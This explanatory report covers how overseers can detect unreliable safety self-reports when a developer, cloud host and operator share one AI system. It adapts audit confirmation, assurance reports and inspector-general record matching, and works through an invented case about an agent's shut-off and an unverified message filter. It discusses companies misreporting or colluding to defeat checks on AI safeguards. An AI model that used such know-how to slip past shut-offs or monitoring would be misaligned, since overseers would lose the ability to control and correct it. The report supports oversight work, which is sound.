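# Detecting unreliable self-reports when several organizations share control of one AI system

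## Who runs what in a shared AI system, and why their reports can disagree

Several organizations often share the work behind what looks like a single AI product. One company trains the model, another rents out the computers it runs on, a third builds an application around it, and a bank, a shop or a ministry uses the application. Each organization that runs part of the system is a co-operator. Overseers (regulators, auditors, insurers and large customers) learn about the system mostly from what its co-operators tell them about their safeguards (measures to prevent, detect or stop harm), what access they have, and what has gone wrong. These statements are self-reports, and they sometimes conflict.

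When reports conflict, an overseer has a reason to look more closely at the point of disagreement. What the overseer can learn from it depends on what each party could have known. If a developer reports no incidents on a platform it cannot see, the report is truthful but provides almost no information.

### The parties and what each can see

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Act distinguishes three roles: the provider of a general-purpose model, the provider of a system built on one, and the deployer. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), divides the work among eight roles. Five roles are enough for comparing reports.

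The developer trains the model and holds its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. The cloud host runs the model on its own machines and sells access. The integrator connects the model to data and tools and writes the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before any user's message. The deployer puts the system into use and decides what it may access. An outside evaluator runs no part of the system and tests whatever the others give it access to.

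One company can fill several of these roles. OpenAI trains the model behind ChatGPT Agent, builds the agent (an AI system that carries out tasks with tools) and serves it to users. HubSpot's Breeze agents run on OpenAI models inside HubSpot's platform, and HubSpot's business customers configure them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents both among 30 widely used agents. It describes agents like Breeze as joint products in which neither the platform nor the customer fully controls, or can see, what the other contributes.

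A common arrangement, in which a business builds on a model that a cloud host serves, looks like this:

| Part of the system | Who can change it | Who can usually see it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Developer | Developer; the host stores a copy |
| System prompt | Integrator | Integrator and deployer; the host, if it keeps prompts |
| Filters on messages in and out | Developer, host and integrator, each for its own filter | Each party, mainly its own |
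| Logs | Host for traffic to the model; integrator for the agent's actions | The party that keeps them, and anyone it shares them with |
| Access rights to data and tools | Deployer decides, integrator builds | Deployer and integrator |
| Shut-off | Host for the model or the account; integrator and deployer for the agent | Whoever operates that particular switch |

The row for filters lists three parties because a system can have several filters. Microsoft's guidance on shared responsibility puts one safety system at the platform layer, where the model runs, and another at the application layer, where the integrator works. "The filter" in a self-report may therefore refer to any of them.

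These responsibilities depend on the type of service. CoSAI holds an application's developer responsible for the system prompt when a business rents the finished application, but holds the business responsible when it builds on a platform. The power to shut off a model also varies, so a general statement about what a developer can do to its model is of little use unless it specifies the deployment. On 12 June 2026, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026), the developer Anthropic decided to withdraw two of its Claude models, citing a US export control directive, but had to ask Amazon's cloud business, AWS, which controlled access, to revoke it for all users. On US military systems, Anthropic could not "access, alter, or shut down" a model once deployed, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's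 *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

Outside evaluators tend to see the least of the system. Staufer and colleagues found documented third-party testing for only three of the 30 agents they studied. Few evaluations of any kind covered the assembled agent rather than the underlying model, and only four agents had their own system card (a developer's published safety report). An evaluator who reports no problems may therefore have tested only the developer's model and not the deployer's agent.

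### Four kinds of safety claim

Self-reports combine claims that need different kinds of evidence. "The agent has a shut-off" is a claim that a safeguard exists, which a configuration file or design document can support. "The shut-off worked all quarter" is a claim about performance over a period, which needs dated logs or test results. "We cannot alter the model once it is installed" is a claim about a party's power over the system, which needs evidence about access rights and how the parts connect. "There were four incidents" is a count, which depends on the definition of "incident" and on the completeness of the reporter's records, meaning the share of real events they contain.

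Auditors distinguish between a safeguard's design and its operating effectiveness. A safeguard is well designed if it would do its job when used as intended, and it operates effectively if it did that job in practice over a stated period. A well-designed shut-off can still fail in March because an engineer changed a password in February. CoSAI asks for configurations and architecture documents as evidence of design, and for logs, monitoring output and tests as evidence of operation. For agents that act with little or no human approval, it asks for shut-off test results every month or after each new deployment.

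Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents they studied, but none for four agents that run autonomously. They relied on published material and correspondence and ran no tests, so they did not establish how many of the documented stop mechanisms would work in practice.

The word "control" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. To an auditor, a control is a safeguard, such as a filter or an approval step. In ordinary speech, control means power over the system. CoSAI uses both senses, asking "which layer's controls failed" after a data leak and elsewhere listing "Maximum Customer Control" as a feature of running a model on rented infrastructure. An organization can easily have one without the other. A host may be able to cut off an agent in seconds but lack the monitoring to know when it should, while an integrator with a dozen filters may have no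 power over the model behind them. Calling the measures "safeguards" and keeping "control" for the power is clearer.

### An invented case: A, B and C

Suppose that C, an online retailer, runs a customer-service agent that answers questions and can issue refunds. Developer A trained the model. Host B serves it from its cloud. C built the agent on B's platform, which makes C both integrator and deployer. A consumer regulator asks all three about the agent's shut-off and its incident log for April to June, and receives these answers:

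| | Shut-off | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Developer A | C can stop the agent at any time through B's platform. A has no means of stopping it. | 2 |
| Host B | B can suspend C's whole account. The platform has no command for stopping a single agent. B received no stop request in the quarter. | 9 |
| Operator C | The shut-off worked in all three monthly tests, each of them run through B's platform. | 4 |

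A and B disagree about whether a safeguard exists, and B and C disagree about whether anyone used it. The three incident totals do not match, and nobody has said whether A's two incidents are among B's nine. All three organizations, however, state that a filter screens customers' messages before they reach the model.

### Why two reports differ

A discrepancy is any difference between two parties' reports about the same thing, or between a report and a record of it. It has five possible causes, and only the last involves dishonesty.

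The parties often count different things. A may count only failures of the model itself, B may count every conversation its classifier flagged, and C may count only mistakes that cost money, so all three totals could be correct. C may also have run its tests on a practice copy of the agent, in an account that B left out of its answer.

One case shows how hard this can be to settle from outside. When AWS began offering Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock, its service for renting models from several developers, Anthropic required that customers' prompts and outputs be kept for 30 days so that reviewers could look for misuse. AWS's launch post of June 2026 warned customers that "your data will leave AWS's data and security boundary". Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, a help page on the same policy, says that for Bedrock "retained data stays in AWS". These statements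 appear to contradict each other. Both could be true if AWS meant the people and systems able to read the data and Anthropic meant the machines that store it, but neither statement defines its terms closely enough to tell. The two companies also describe the retention period differently. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says the data will be kept for at least 30 days by default, while AWS says up to 30 days, and both can be right only if the period is exactly 30 days.

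A host's retention and monitoring can also vary by customer. AWS exempts eligible customers from retention until the end of 2026 (*Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*). Microsoft lets eligible customers apply to have its abuse monitoring modified, and warns that detection may be less accurate without human review. A host can therefore truthfully report that it monitors for abuse while one of its customers truthfully reports that nobody reviews that customer's traffic.

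Reports written at different times can conflict because the system changed in between. According to AWS's *Data retention* as it stood in June 2026, the host shared Fable 5 customers' prompts and outputs with Anthropic. By October AWS had rewritten the page, and according to the new version, the host does any human review itself and shares nothing with the developer. An overseer who compared a June statement from one company with an October statement from the other would see a contradiction, although only the practice had changed. The customer's settings could also mislead the overseer. The June option, "provider_data_share", remains as a legacy setting, and a customer who turned it on then may still have it on, although it no longer causes any sharing.

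Reports can also disagree because each party sees only part of the system. Organizations see little of the supply chain beyond the companies they have contracts with, a limit that Cobbe and colleagues, whose work *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) summarizes, call the "accountability horizon". *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that organizations don't share what they know about risks, most likely to protect commercial confidentiality, and that a supplier may not know it has created a risk at all. InfoQ reports that before Fable 5, developers never saw the prompts and outputs of customers who used their models on Bedrock. A developer's incident count would therefore have missed any incident there that the host or a customer didn't pass on. This may also explain Developer A's low total in the invented case.

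Reports can be wrong without anyone intending to mislead, and this is probably common. Staufer and colleagues had a second annotator review every entry in their index, and the two annotators differed on 37 of 1,350 entries, just under 3 percent, even though they used the same kind of public documents and a shared protocol. Companies searching their own logs can go wrong in more ways. For example, InfoQ reports that Bedrock recorded changes to the new data-sharing setting under a different event source from ordinary Bedrock activity, so a security team watching only the usual source would miss them and could report in good faith that nobody had changed the setting. Similarly, B's claim that it received no stop requests might rest on a search of the wrong log.

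The last reason is misreporting, in which a party says something it knows is false or leaves out something it knows the overseer wants. C, for example, may have run no tests. CoSAI's example of a customer-service chatbot that leaks personal data after an attacker slips it hostile instructions shows the incentive to misreport. The model provider blames the configuration, the cloud provider blames its tenant, and the application team blames the model's limits. None of these statements has to be a lie, but each shifts responsibility for the failure to someone else.

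Any of the five causes can produce the same pair of conflicting statements, and a party caught misreporting can blame any of the other four. A regulator therefore cannot identify the cause from the discrepancy alone. Asking each party which version, period and definition it had in mind takes little effort and will resolve many conflicts. For the rest, the regulator needs evidence that the reporter did not shape. This can be an answer obtained directly from an outside party, which auditors call confirmation, or an independent record, one that someone else made for another purpose and that the reporter cannot edit.

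### When the reports agree

Matching reports can also mislead, because a second report adds little evidence if it draws on the same source as the first. Nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues examined run on models from three families, GPT, Claude and Gemini, and most of the chat-based agents rely on the underlying model's documentation. When an integrator's account of its agent's safety matches the developer's, the integrator may have taken it from the developer's system card.

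The partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI is an early example. In its reply to a British government request about AI safety policies, Microsoft (2023) asked that its answers and OpenAI's be "read together". The two companies ran a joint board that reviewed new models before release, and Microsoft's customer guidance built on OpenAI's system cards. Microsoft also described its own later safety review, at the product stage. An overseer comparing the two replies would have had to work out whether each finding came from the joint review or from Microsoft's own.

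Reports can also agree because each party believes that another one runs the safeguard. For example, A, B and C could all tell the regulator that the filter is running when nobody has turned it on. A says this because it knows that hosts normally filter messages. B offers a filter and assumes that C has turned it on. C has read in B's sales material that the platform comes with filtering.

When companies share an AI product, each could assume that the other is handling its safeguards. Staufer and colleagues found that platforms for building agents generally offer guardrails as optional modules for the customer to choose, and they found no documented guardrails for nine of the 30 agents. A chart of duties does not remove the risk by itself. For content filtering in everyday use, CoSAI lists the model provider as "accountable" and the deploying organization as "responsible". In project management,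 the accountable party answers for the outcome and the responsible party does the work, but a hurried reader at either company could conclude that the job belongs to the other.

A system can fail even when some of its parts work correctly. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) describes this problem in AI hiring tools, where split responsibilities let each party claim compliance while the combined system discriminates against applicants. It advises auditors to establish which party controls each component, then test the components separately and together.

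## How auditors check one party's word with another

If a company tells its auditor that a customer owes it $20,000, the auditor can check the invoice, but the company wrote the invoice and could have falsified it too. The auditor therefore writes to the customer and asks what it owes. This method, called confirmation, is probably the most fully developed way to check one organization's self-report against what another organization knows. Researchers have measured how often it catches errors and found that it does so less often than auditors think.

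The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of companies listed in the United States, but confirmation is older than the board. According to the PCAOB (2023), an auditing treatise noted its importance in 1912, but American auditors have had to confirm customers' debts, with some exemptions, only since 1939. The profession adopted that requirement in response to the fraud at McKesson & Robbins, which had reported false inventories and customer debts. Its auditors had used other procedures instead of writing to the customers, and had missed the fraud. The current rules are in the PCAOB's *AS 2310* (2023), which applies to audits of fiscal years ending on or after June 15, 2025.

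### From request to reply

The auditor chooses which items to confirm, because a company that made the choice could steer the auditor away from the false ones. The auditor needs a respondent who knows the answer and has no strong reason to distort it. If management says a customer is unlikely to reply, the auditor has to consider that management may have its own reasons for not wanting the confirmation request sent. The auditor also has to check the respondent's address, because it usually comes from the company. Some auditors compare it with the street address or e-mail domain on the respondent's own website.

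The auditor sends the request directly to the respondent, who replies directly to the auditor. Under PCAOB rules, a company's internal auditors may help the outside auditor in other ways, but they may not select the items, send the requests or receive the replies. Many internal auditors objected that this restriction called their independence into question. The board said it did not intend that and kept the restriction. If a respondent sends its answer to the company by mistake, the auditor must ask the respondent to send it again. The auditor must also treat an answer given only by telephone as a failure to respond.

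Next, the auditor judges whether the reply is reliable. AS 2310 lists warning signs: the reply comes from a different address than the one the auditor wrote to, it is unsigned, or it contains no trace of the original request. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a customer that answers all auditors from one central mailbox, but the auditor has to check.

A reply that differs from what the company told the auditor is called an exception. In the PCAOB's worked example, the customer with the $20,000 invoice replies that it owes only $18,000. It had overpaid a different invoice and deducted the extra $2,000 from this one, while the company had applied the money elsewhere. Neither party's books were false, but the auditor had to examine the customer's purchase orders and payments to establish that, rather than simply accept the company's explanation. The auditor must also consider whether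 the exceptions, singly or together, point to a weakness in the company's own safeguards. Thirty misapplied payments, for example, would suggest that nobody is checking how payments are applied, even though a single one may not matter much.

If an outside party doesn't reply, the auditor follows up and, if that fails, looks for other evidence. For a customer's debt, this could be a later payment or a carrier's shipping documents. For cash, the auditor can look at the account on the bank's own secure website. The standard also lets auditors skip the letter for cash and customers' debts if they can get reliable evidence by directly accessing records that an outside party maintains. An overseer of an AI system could do the same with read access to a host's logs, and would then depend less on the host's willingness to answer questions. Auditors can't count on that willingness, because the outside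 parties they write to generally have no legal duty to reply. A regulator may be able to compel an answer.

The international standard, ISA 505, follows much the same steps but has no general presumption that auditors will confirm cash and customers' debts. Auditors decide case by case according to the risk. ISA 505 is stricter about exceptions, which auditors must investigate to see whether they indicate a misstatement, whereas the PCAOB chose not to require auditors to find the cause of every one. If a company refuses to let the auditor write to somebody, under ISA 505 the auditor asks why, looks for evidence that the reason is valid, reconsiders the risk of fraud and does other work instead. If the refusal is unreasonable, the auditor takes it to the people who oversee management.

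### Positive, negative and blank requests

How much an auditor can rely on a reply depends on the wording of the request. A positive request asks the recipient to reply whether or not the figure is right: "Our client's records show that you owe $20,000. Do you agree?" A negative request asks for a reply only if the figure is wrong. A blank request leaves out the figure and asks the recipient to supply it.

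Negative requests are cheap, but a recipient who doesn't reply may have checked the figure and agreed with it, or may have thrown the letter away unopened. AS 2310 therefore doesn't accept negative requests as sufficient evidence by themselves. They can supplement other work, for example when the risk is low, the auditor has already tested the company's safeguards, and the accounts are many, small and alike. ISA 505 is a little more permissive and allows negative requests as the only direct test of the figures if the auditor has found the risk to be low, has evidence that the relevant safeguards work, is dealing with many small and similar items, expects very few exceptions, and knows of no reason why recipients would ignore the letter.

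Overseers can unintentionally send negative requests, which ask for a reply only if the recipient disagrees. For example, a regulator might circulate a developer's incident list to hosts and customers "for any corrections." If nobody replies, the regulator doesn't know whether anybody compared the list with their own logs.

A blank request leaves out the figure, so the recipient can't simply agree with it and is more likely to answer from their own records. Finding the figure takes effort, so fewer people reply. The PCAOB acknowledges the lower response rate but still considers the answers more reliable.

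### How often people object to a wrong figure

A real audit can't show how many errors confirmation misses, because nobody knows how many there were. Several researchers therefore put errors into the confirmation requests and counted the recipients who objected. Few businesses were willing to help, since it meant sending their customers wrong bills. Two dissertations, *Selection Among Alternative Confirmation Forms* (Warren, 1973) and *An Empirical Study of Nonsampling Errors in the Confirmation of Accounts Receivable* (Yeary, 1975), describe the early experiments, and each adds a new one.

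Davis, Neter and Palmer (1967) worked with a bank in Saint Paul, Minnesota. They left the balances unchanged but printed a code number under the balance on each customer's bank statement and a different one on the auditor's copy, then asked customers to compare the two. For his 1969 dissertation, Eugene Sauls altered the balances themselves. He had a Chicago bank overstate 30 customers' loans by about 10 percent and a Michigan credit union misstate 60 members' savings, half upward and half downward. The bank's customers reacted so badly that he couldn't send reminders to those with wrong balances.

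Hubbard and Bullington (1972) used a heating-oil distributor in Virginia, where a company officer made each error look like a typing mistake. Warren used the same credit union as Sauls and sent 560 requests with balances misstated by 5 or 10 percent. He held back the members' quarterly statements so they would have to rely on their own records. Yeary misstated the balances of customers of a men's clothing store in Oklahoma by 5 or 20 percent.

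| Experiment | Recipients | Reported the error, positive request | Reported the error, negative request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davis, Neter and Palmer | Bank customers, altered code number | 59% | 44% |
| Sauls | Bank borrowers | 43% | Not tested |
| Sauls | Credit union savers | About 67% (balance too high), 80% (too low) | Not tested |
| Hubbard and Bullington | Heating-oil customers | 49% | 40% |
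| Warren | Credit union members | 29% of those who replied | 17% |
| Yeary | Clothing-store customers | 46% | 19% |

The figures for Sauls's savers are the midpoints of wide ranges, because each group had only 30 people. Warren's 29 percent leaves out everyone who didn't reply. It would be even lower if it counted them as failures to object, as the other positive rates do.

Some people who received a wrong figure never answered, and others wrote back and agreed with it. An auditor knows who didn't answer and can look for other evidence in those cases. In Saint Paul, about 92 percent of the customers who received a positive request with an altered code number replied, but only 59 percent reported the difference, so nearly a third of recipients returned the form without catching it. In Oklahoma, Yeary sent 136 positive requests with wrong balances. Sixty-three recipients corrected the balance,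 31 didn't answer, and 42 confirmed the wrong one. In a real audit, the auditor would have counted those 42 replies as good evidence from an independent source.

An agreeing reply is still useful evidence, though well short of proof. In the same experiment, 81 percent of customers whose balances were right confirmed them, as did 31 percent of those whose balances were wrong. If one account in ten is wrong, then at those rates an agreeing reply lowers the chance of an error in that account from 10 percent to about 4 percent.

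Silence after a negative request may be no evidence that the balance is correct. Warren also sent 60 negative requests with correct balances, and about 21 percent of the recipients objected, compared with 17 percent when the balance was wrong. The samples are too small to show that wrong balances draw fewer objections than correct ones, but they give no sign that a wrong balance made his recipients more likely to object.

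*An Investigation of Confirmation Response Timing* (Caster and Sriram, 1996) notes that earlier researchers mostly assumed that people who confirmed false figures had signed without checking. The paper reanalysed data from one field experiment to see whether the timing of replies was informative. Recipients with more transactions took longer to answer, but timing did not depend on whether the figure was wrong, by how much, or in whose favour. An auditor therefore can't identify misstated accounts from late replies.

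Familiarity may be part of the explanation. Hubbard and Bullington found that customers who had recently received a monthly statement caught significantly fewer errors than those who hadn't, and suggested that people who have just agreed with one statement don't look hard at the next. The Journal of Accountancy, however, advises that enclosing a statement with the request may make recipients more likely to reply and to spot discrepancies. Both could be right, because an enclosed statement gives recipients something to compare, while one that arrived two weeks earlier gives them a reason not to check carefully. The second situation seems more common for AI systems. A host that has already approved a customer's safety summary for a sales brochure will probably not study it again when a regulator sends it.

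Customers objected more often to larger errors. When Yeary overstated what they owed by 5 percent, 13 of 34 corrected the figure, compared with 20 of 34 when the overstatement was 20 percent. Of the 14 who didn't correct the 20 percent error, nine didn't answer and five agreed to the figure.

#### Errors that suit the respondent

The experiments suggest, though not strongly, that people are more likely to report a bill that is too high than one that is too low. Warren found that the effect of an error's direction differed between loans and savings, and Yeary summarizes the pattern by saying that members were better at catching errors that went against them. In Hubbard and Bullington's experiment, customers reported 51 percent of overcharges and 46 percent of undercharges on positive requests, and 44 and 35 percent on negative ones. In Yeary's, customers reported 49 percent of overcharges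 and 44 percent of undercharges on positive requests, and 13 people objected to each kind of error on negative requests. Neither experiment found a statistically significant difference. In Saint Paul, where the error was in a code number and nobody stood to gain or lose, direction made no difference, as one would expect if self-interest drives the bias.

Caster, Elder and Janvrin's 2008 research review, *A Summary of Research and Enforcement Release Evidence on Confirmation Use*, lists directional bias among the main barriers to effective confirmation, along with low response rates and respondents' mistakes. The bias is probably real, though modest for small household debts, and it could well be larger between companies with more at stake. In the invented case, if C understates its incidents and the regulator asks B to confirm the total, B has little reason to correct it, because a low total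 makes B's platform look good too.

#### What blank requests add

Nobody can plant an error in a blank request, so these experiments couldn't measure how often the blank form detects errors. Warren assumed that it would catch every one. The researchers could measure how well people answered, and the results were poor. Of Warren's members who returned a blank form, 47 percent supplied a balance that matched the credit union's correct figure, while 95 percent of those who were shown the correct figure agreed with it. In Yeary's experiment, 38 of 70 recipients filled in the right balance, eight filled in a wrong one, one returned the form without a figure and 23 didn't reply. When the correct balance was printed on the form, 57 of 70 confirmed it and nobody disputed it.

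So a blank request produces false alarms, and the auditor has to spend time on them. I would not read this as a case against blank requests where the stakes are high, since

 a false alarm costs the auditor some work while a false agreement hides the error. An earlier survey suggests how to get better answers. In 1963 Scott Maynes asked members of a federal credit union to report their own balances, telling some to consult their records and others not to. Of those who did look, 85 percent came within 1 percent of the true savings balance, against 49 percent of those who answered from memory. A blank request should therefore ask which records the respondent consulted. Sorkin (1978) studied a compromise, in which the form lists several amounts, one of them correct, and the recipient has to pick.

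Auditors appear to expect confirmation to detect much more than it does in experiments. In *Accounts Receivable Confirmation Usage And Effectiveness*, Armitage surveyed practicing auditors, whose estimates of the detection rates for positive and negative requests were 20 to 40 percentage points above the measured rates. They did correctly rate negative requests as weaker evidence. An auditor who overestimates confirmation this much will do too little other audit work.

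These rates don't transfer directly to AI companies. The recipients were mostly private individuals with small balances, half a century ago, whereas a cloud host has searchable logs and staff to search them. But the experiments don't show that businesses take more care. In Hubbard and Bullington's experiment, 71 percent of commercial customers replied, compared with 87 percent of households. An overseer who wants a rate for AI co-operators would have to measure it, for example by planting known incidents and counting how many the co-operators report.

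### Forged replies and willing accomplices

The recipients in these experiments were careless at worst, but in fraud cases somebody is trying to defeat the procedure. In *Enforcement release evidence on the audit confirmation process*, Janvrin, Caster and Elder (2010) reviewed enforcement cases brought by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They found auditors who had never established that a reply was authentic, companies that had colluded with their customers or suppliers, and managers who had asked the auditor not to confirm particular accounts. In some cases the auditors might have found the fraud if they had confirmed more, such as large cash balances or the terms of major transactions. Because the sample consists of audits that went wrong, it shows how confirmation can fail but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

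The PCAOB cites two well-known examples from 2020. The SEC brought a case over the audits of a Mexican homebuilder that had committed a multi-billion-dollar fraud, because the auditors had not properly evaluated the replies they received about its cash. The *Financial Times* reported that the auditor of Wirecard, a German payments company, had failed for three years to check its bank statements. The auditor may never have asked the Singapore bank that supposedly held the money. PCAOB inspectors also repeatedly found auditors who had not verified where an electronic reply came from, or who had let company staff send the requests or collect the answers.

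Direct delivery protects against forgery but not against a respondent who is in on the deception. The auditor's main defence against that is to choose the respondent carefully. If the audited company is the respondent's only customer, or a major one, the respondent's staff may give way to pressure from the company's management. This risk is quite relevant to AI systems because co-operators are one another's customers and suppliers, and sometimes investors. A host asked about its largest customer, for example, is an outside party but has a stake in the answer.

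Auditors can ask about terms as well as amounts. Under AS 2310, they should consider confirming the terms of a transaction that is complex or unusual and carries a significant risk, including any side agreement they have reason to suspect. The equivalent for an AI system would be to ask the host whether it has exempted a customer from any of its usual monitoring or data retention. The terms on Amazon's and Microsoft's platforms show that such exemptions exist and are legitimate, but a general statement about the host's safeguards will not reveal them.

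Many banks now answer auditors only through a third organization's electronic service, which carries requests and replies. That organization could alter the messages or let someone else alter them. The auditor has to understand how the service prevents interception, determine that those safeguards are well designed and work in practice, and find out whether the audited company could override them, for example because it owns part of the service. If the company could, the auditor is not allowed to use the service. If the service only has a weak safeguard, the auditor may be able to compensate with other tests, such as checking system logs for unauthorized access. The same questions apply to shared dashboards and compliance portals for AI systems, because C could alter a reply sent to the regulator through a portal that C administers.

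### A request about C's shut-off

In the invented case, C reports three successful shut-off tests and B reports no stop requests, so the regulator writes to B. A leading version of the request might read:

> Operator C reports that it tested the shut-off on its customer-service agent in April, May and June, each time through your platform, and that all three tests succeeded. Please tick one box and return this form: ☐ Agree ☐ Disagree

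This is a positive request, and an account manager at B could answer it in ten seconds. B can see from it what C has said, so B can tailor its answer or call C first. The request also leaves "shut-off" and "succeeded" undefined. If B ticks "Agree", the regulator has lost the chance to find a useful disagreement and has learned almost nothing about the agent.

A blank version asks for the facts from which the regulator can work out the answer:

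> For the period 1 April to 30 June, please list from your records every action that stopped, paused, suspended or disconnected any application or account belonging to Operator C, and every request to do so. Include practice and test accounts. For each entry, give the date and time (with time zone), the account and application, who or what made the request, what your platform did, and the time of the next call to the model, if any. If you find no entries, write "none". Either way, name the logs you searched, the dates they cover and the person who searched them. Please reply in writing to this office only, and do not discuss the request with Operator C.

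The request covers stop requests and the actions taken on them separately, because a stop request that the platform ignored matters as much as one that it carried out. It avoids the word "shut-off", which B and C may understand differently. It also covers the next call to the model, because the agent could still be working, or working again, a second after a command returns "stopped". The question about logs is included because, given Maynes's result, an answer from memory is weak evidence.

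If B replies with three entries, all in a practice account, then B's first answer and C's were both honest, and the regulator knows that nobody has tested the shut-off on the live agent. If B writes "none" after searching the right logs for the whole quarter, the reply is a genuine exception, and the regulator should ask C for its test records and compare their times with the agent's activity. C may have cut the agent's access to the refund system instead of using B's platform, in which case the shut-off works but C described it wrongly. If B doesn't answer, or answers only by telephone, the regulator needs other evidence, such as B's billing records for the hours of the supposed tests.

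### Reports on outsourced services

Confirmation works best for a fact that someone can look up, such as a balance or a logged command. A safeguard that has to work every day for a year is harder to confirm in a letter. When a company relies on an outside service for something important, its auditor will often read an assurance report instead. For this report, an independent auditor examines the service provider once, and all of the provider's customers can use the result.

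In the United States, auditors' reports on a service provider's safeguards are called SOC reports, for System and Organization Controls. A SOC 1 report covers safeguards that affect customers' financial statements, and a SOC 2 report covers security and related matters such as availability and privacy. ISAE 3402 is the international standard for reports like SOC 1. In both systems, a Type 1 report gives an opinion on whether the safeguards were well designed at a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months, and describes the auditor's tests and results. Only a Type 2 report could support a claim like "the shut-off worked all quarter", and only if the auditor tested the shut-off.

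The period a report covers seldom matches the one the reader cares about. Some providers supply a "bridge letter" for the months after that period ends. The PCAOB sets no limit on the length of this gap and leaves auditors to judge it, considering what has changed in the meantime. For an AI service whose models and default settings change every few weeks, even a short gap deserves suspicion.

A report's scope causes more trouble than its dates. Service providers have their own suppliers, and a report can deal with them in two ways. Under the inclusive method, the auditor also tests the supplier's relevant safeguards. Under the carve-out method, the report names the supplier's service but excludes its safeguards, stating only which ones the provider assumes are in place. Reports also list safeguards that the provider assumes its customers will run, typically including removing the accounts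 of employees who leave. American auditors call these complementary user entity controls. The provider's auditor doesn't test whether customers carry them out.

These assumptions are reasonable, since a host can't manage its customers' staff. But they allow a safeguard to be missing from the whole system while every report on it is clean. Take the message filter that A, B and C all say is running, and suppose that each of them has an assurance report:

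| Report on | What the auditor tested | What the report assumes others do |
|---|---|---|
| Developer A | Only approved staff can change the model's weights | Hosts filter customers' messages |
| Host B | The filter blocks harmful messages on accounts where it is on | Customers turn the filter on |
| Operator C | Managers approve every change to the agent's refund limits | B filters messages before they reach the model |

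All three auditors could do their work properly and give a favourable opinion even though nobody has turned on the filter for C's account, because nobody was supposed to test whether it was on. Reading any one report more carefully wouldn't reveal the problem, because each is accurate about its own subject.

An overseer can find an untested assumption by comparing the reports. Every assumption in one report should match a test in another, covering the same product and the same dates. C's report assumes that B filters messages, and B's auditor tested the filter, but only on accounts where it was on. B's report assumes that customers turn the filter on, and nothing in C's report corresponds to that. The overseer should also check whether C's auditor tested B's platform or just relied on B's report. If the auditor relied on B's report, the two favourable opinions of the platform share a source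 and should count as one.

After finding the gap, the regulator can send B another blank request for the filter's setting on C's account on each day from April to June.

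## What inspectors general find when they match self-reports with other records

A confirmation request only works if somebody answers it carefully. An overseer who can obtain the other party's records can compare them with the self-report and check thousands of events at once, without asking anyone to confirm them. US inspectors general have done this on a large scale in health care, and in 2026 several of them published reviews of government AI.

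An inspector general heads an office that audits and investigates its own government agency. Coleman (2026), in *SBA Hot Topic Tuesday*, describes the one at the Small Business Administration (SBA) as independent of the agency's managers and required to report to both Congress and the agency's head. These offices make recommendations, and the agency says whether it agrees. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) does similar work across the whole government for Congress.

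### How record matching works

Record matching starts with events that two parties must each write down. When a nursing home resident falls, breaks a hip and goes into hospital, the home has to record the fall in its assessment of the resident. The hospital has to describe the injury in its bill to Medicare, the public health insurance program for Americans over 65 and some younger people with disabilities. The bill is independent of the home's record because the hospital writes it to get paid and the home can't edit it.

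To match the records, the overseer needs an identifier that appears in both sets, such as the patient's insurance number. The overseer also needs a time window, because two organizations may date the same event differently. The window has to be wide enough to link records of the same event, but not so wide that the bill for one fall can be matched to a form about another.

After linking the entries, the overseer divides the number of events missing from the self-report by the number of linked events. This gives the unreported share, and subtracting it from one gives the reporter's completeness for that kind of event. Repeating the calculation for different groups of reporters shows which group omits the largest share.

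### Serious falls in nursing homes

The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) used this method to check whether nursing homes report serious falls. For *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025), HHS OIG staff searched Medicare hospital bills from July 2022 to June 2023 for admissions caused by a fall with a major injury, such as a fracture or bleeding around the brain. They used each patient's Medicare number to find the discharge assessment, a form that a home must complete within 14 days when a resident leaves for hospital. They matched the bill to the assessment if the resident had left the home within one day of the hospital admission.

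On the form, the home records how many falls with major injury the resident has had since the last assessment. The inspectors counted a fall as unreported if the home had recorded none. They matched 42,236 falls at 12,549 homes, and the homes had failed to report 18,369 of them, or 43 percent.

Families choosing a nursing home can look up its fall rate on Care Compare, the public website of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare. CMS calculates these rates from the homes' own assessments, so a home that omits falls looks safer. HHS OIG found that homes with the lowest published rates (at most 2 percent of long-stay residents) had omitted almost two-thirds of their matched falls, while homes with the highest rates (5 percent or more) had omitted about one-third. One large nonprofit home in New York reported only 3 of its 13 falls. Its published rate was 1.3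 percent, against a national average of 3.4 percent, and it had the maximum five stars for overall quality.

Omissions can reverse a ranking. Suppose homes X and Y each have 200 residents and every serious fall leads to a hospital bill.

| | Home X | Home Y |
|---|---|---|
| Serious falls | 20 | 10 |
| Falls the home reported | 4 | 9 |
| Published fall rate | 2% | 4.5% |
| Actual fall rate | 10% | 5% |
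| Unreported share | 80% | 10% |

A family comparing the published rates would choose X, where a resident is twice as likely to have a serious fall. A regulator that inspects the homes with the highest published rates would go to Y. If Y becomes more careful and reports its tenth fall, its published rate rises to 5 percent and it looks even worse. The regulator can find X's 16 missing falls only by checking the hospital bills.

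Arithmetic explains part of the real pattern. Omitting falls lowers a home's published rate, so homes that omit many will tend to have the lowest rates, whatever their reasons. This alone makes a low rate poor evidence of safety. HHS OIG went further and concluded that low rates are likely due to omissions rather than few falls. This is plausible, but the inspectors couldn't calculate any home's true rate, because the published rates also cover falls that led to no hospital stay or to one that another insurer paid for.

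The 43 percent figure is also easy to misapply. Homes omitted 54 percent of falls among residents who stayed 100 days or fewer but only 27 percent among those who stayed longer, and the published average of 3.4 percent covers only long stays. If homes omitted 27 percent of all serious falls among long-stay residents, the true average would be about 4.7 percent, rather than the 6 percent obtained by correcting with the 43 percent figure.

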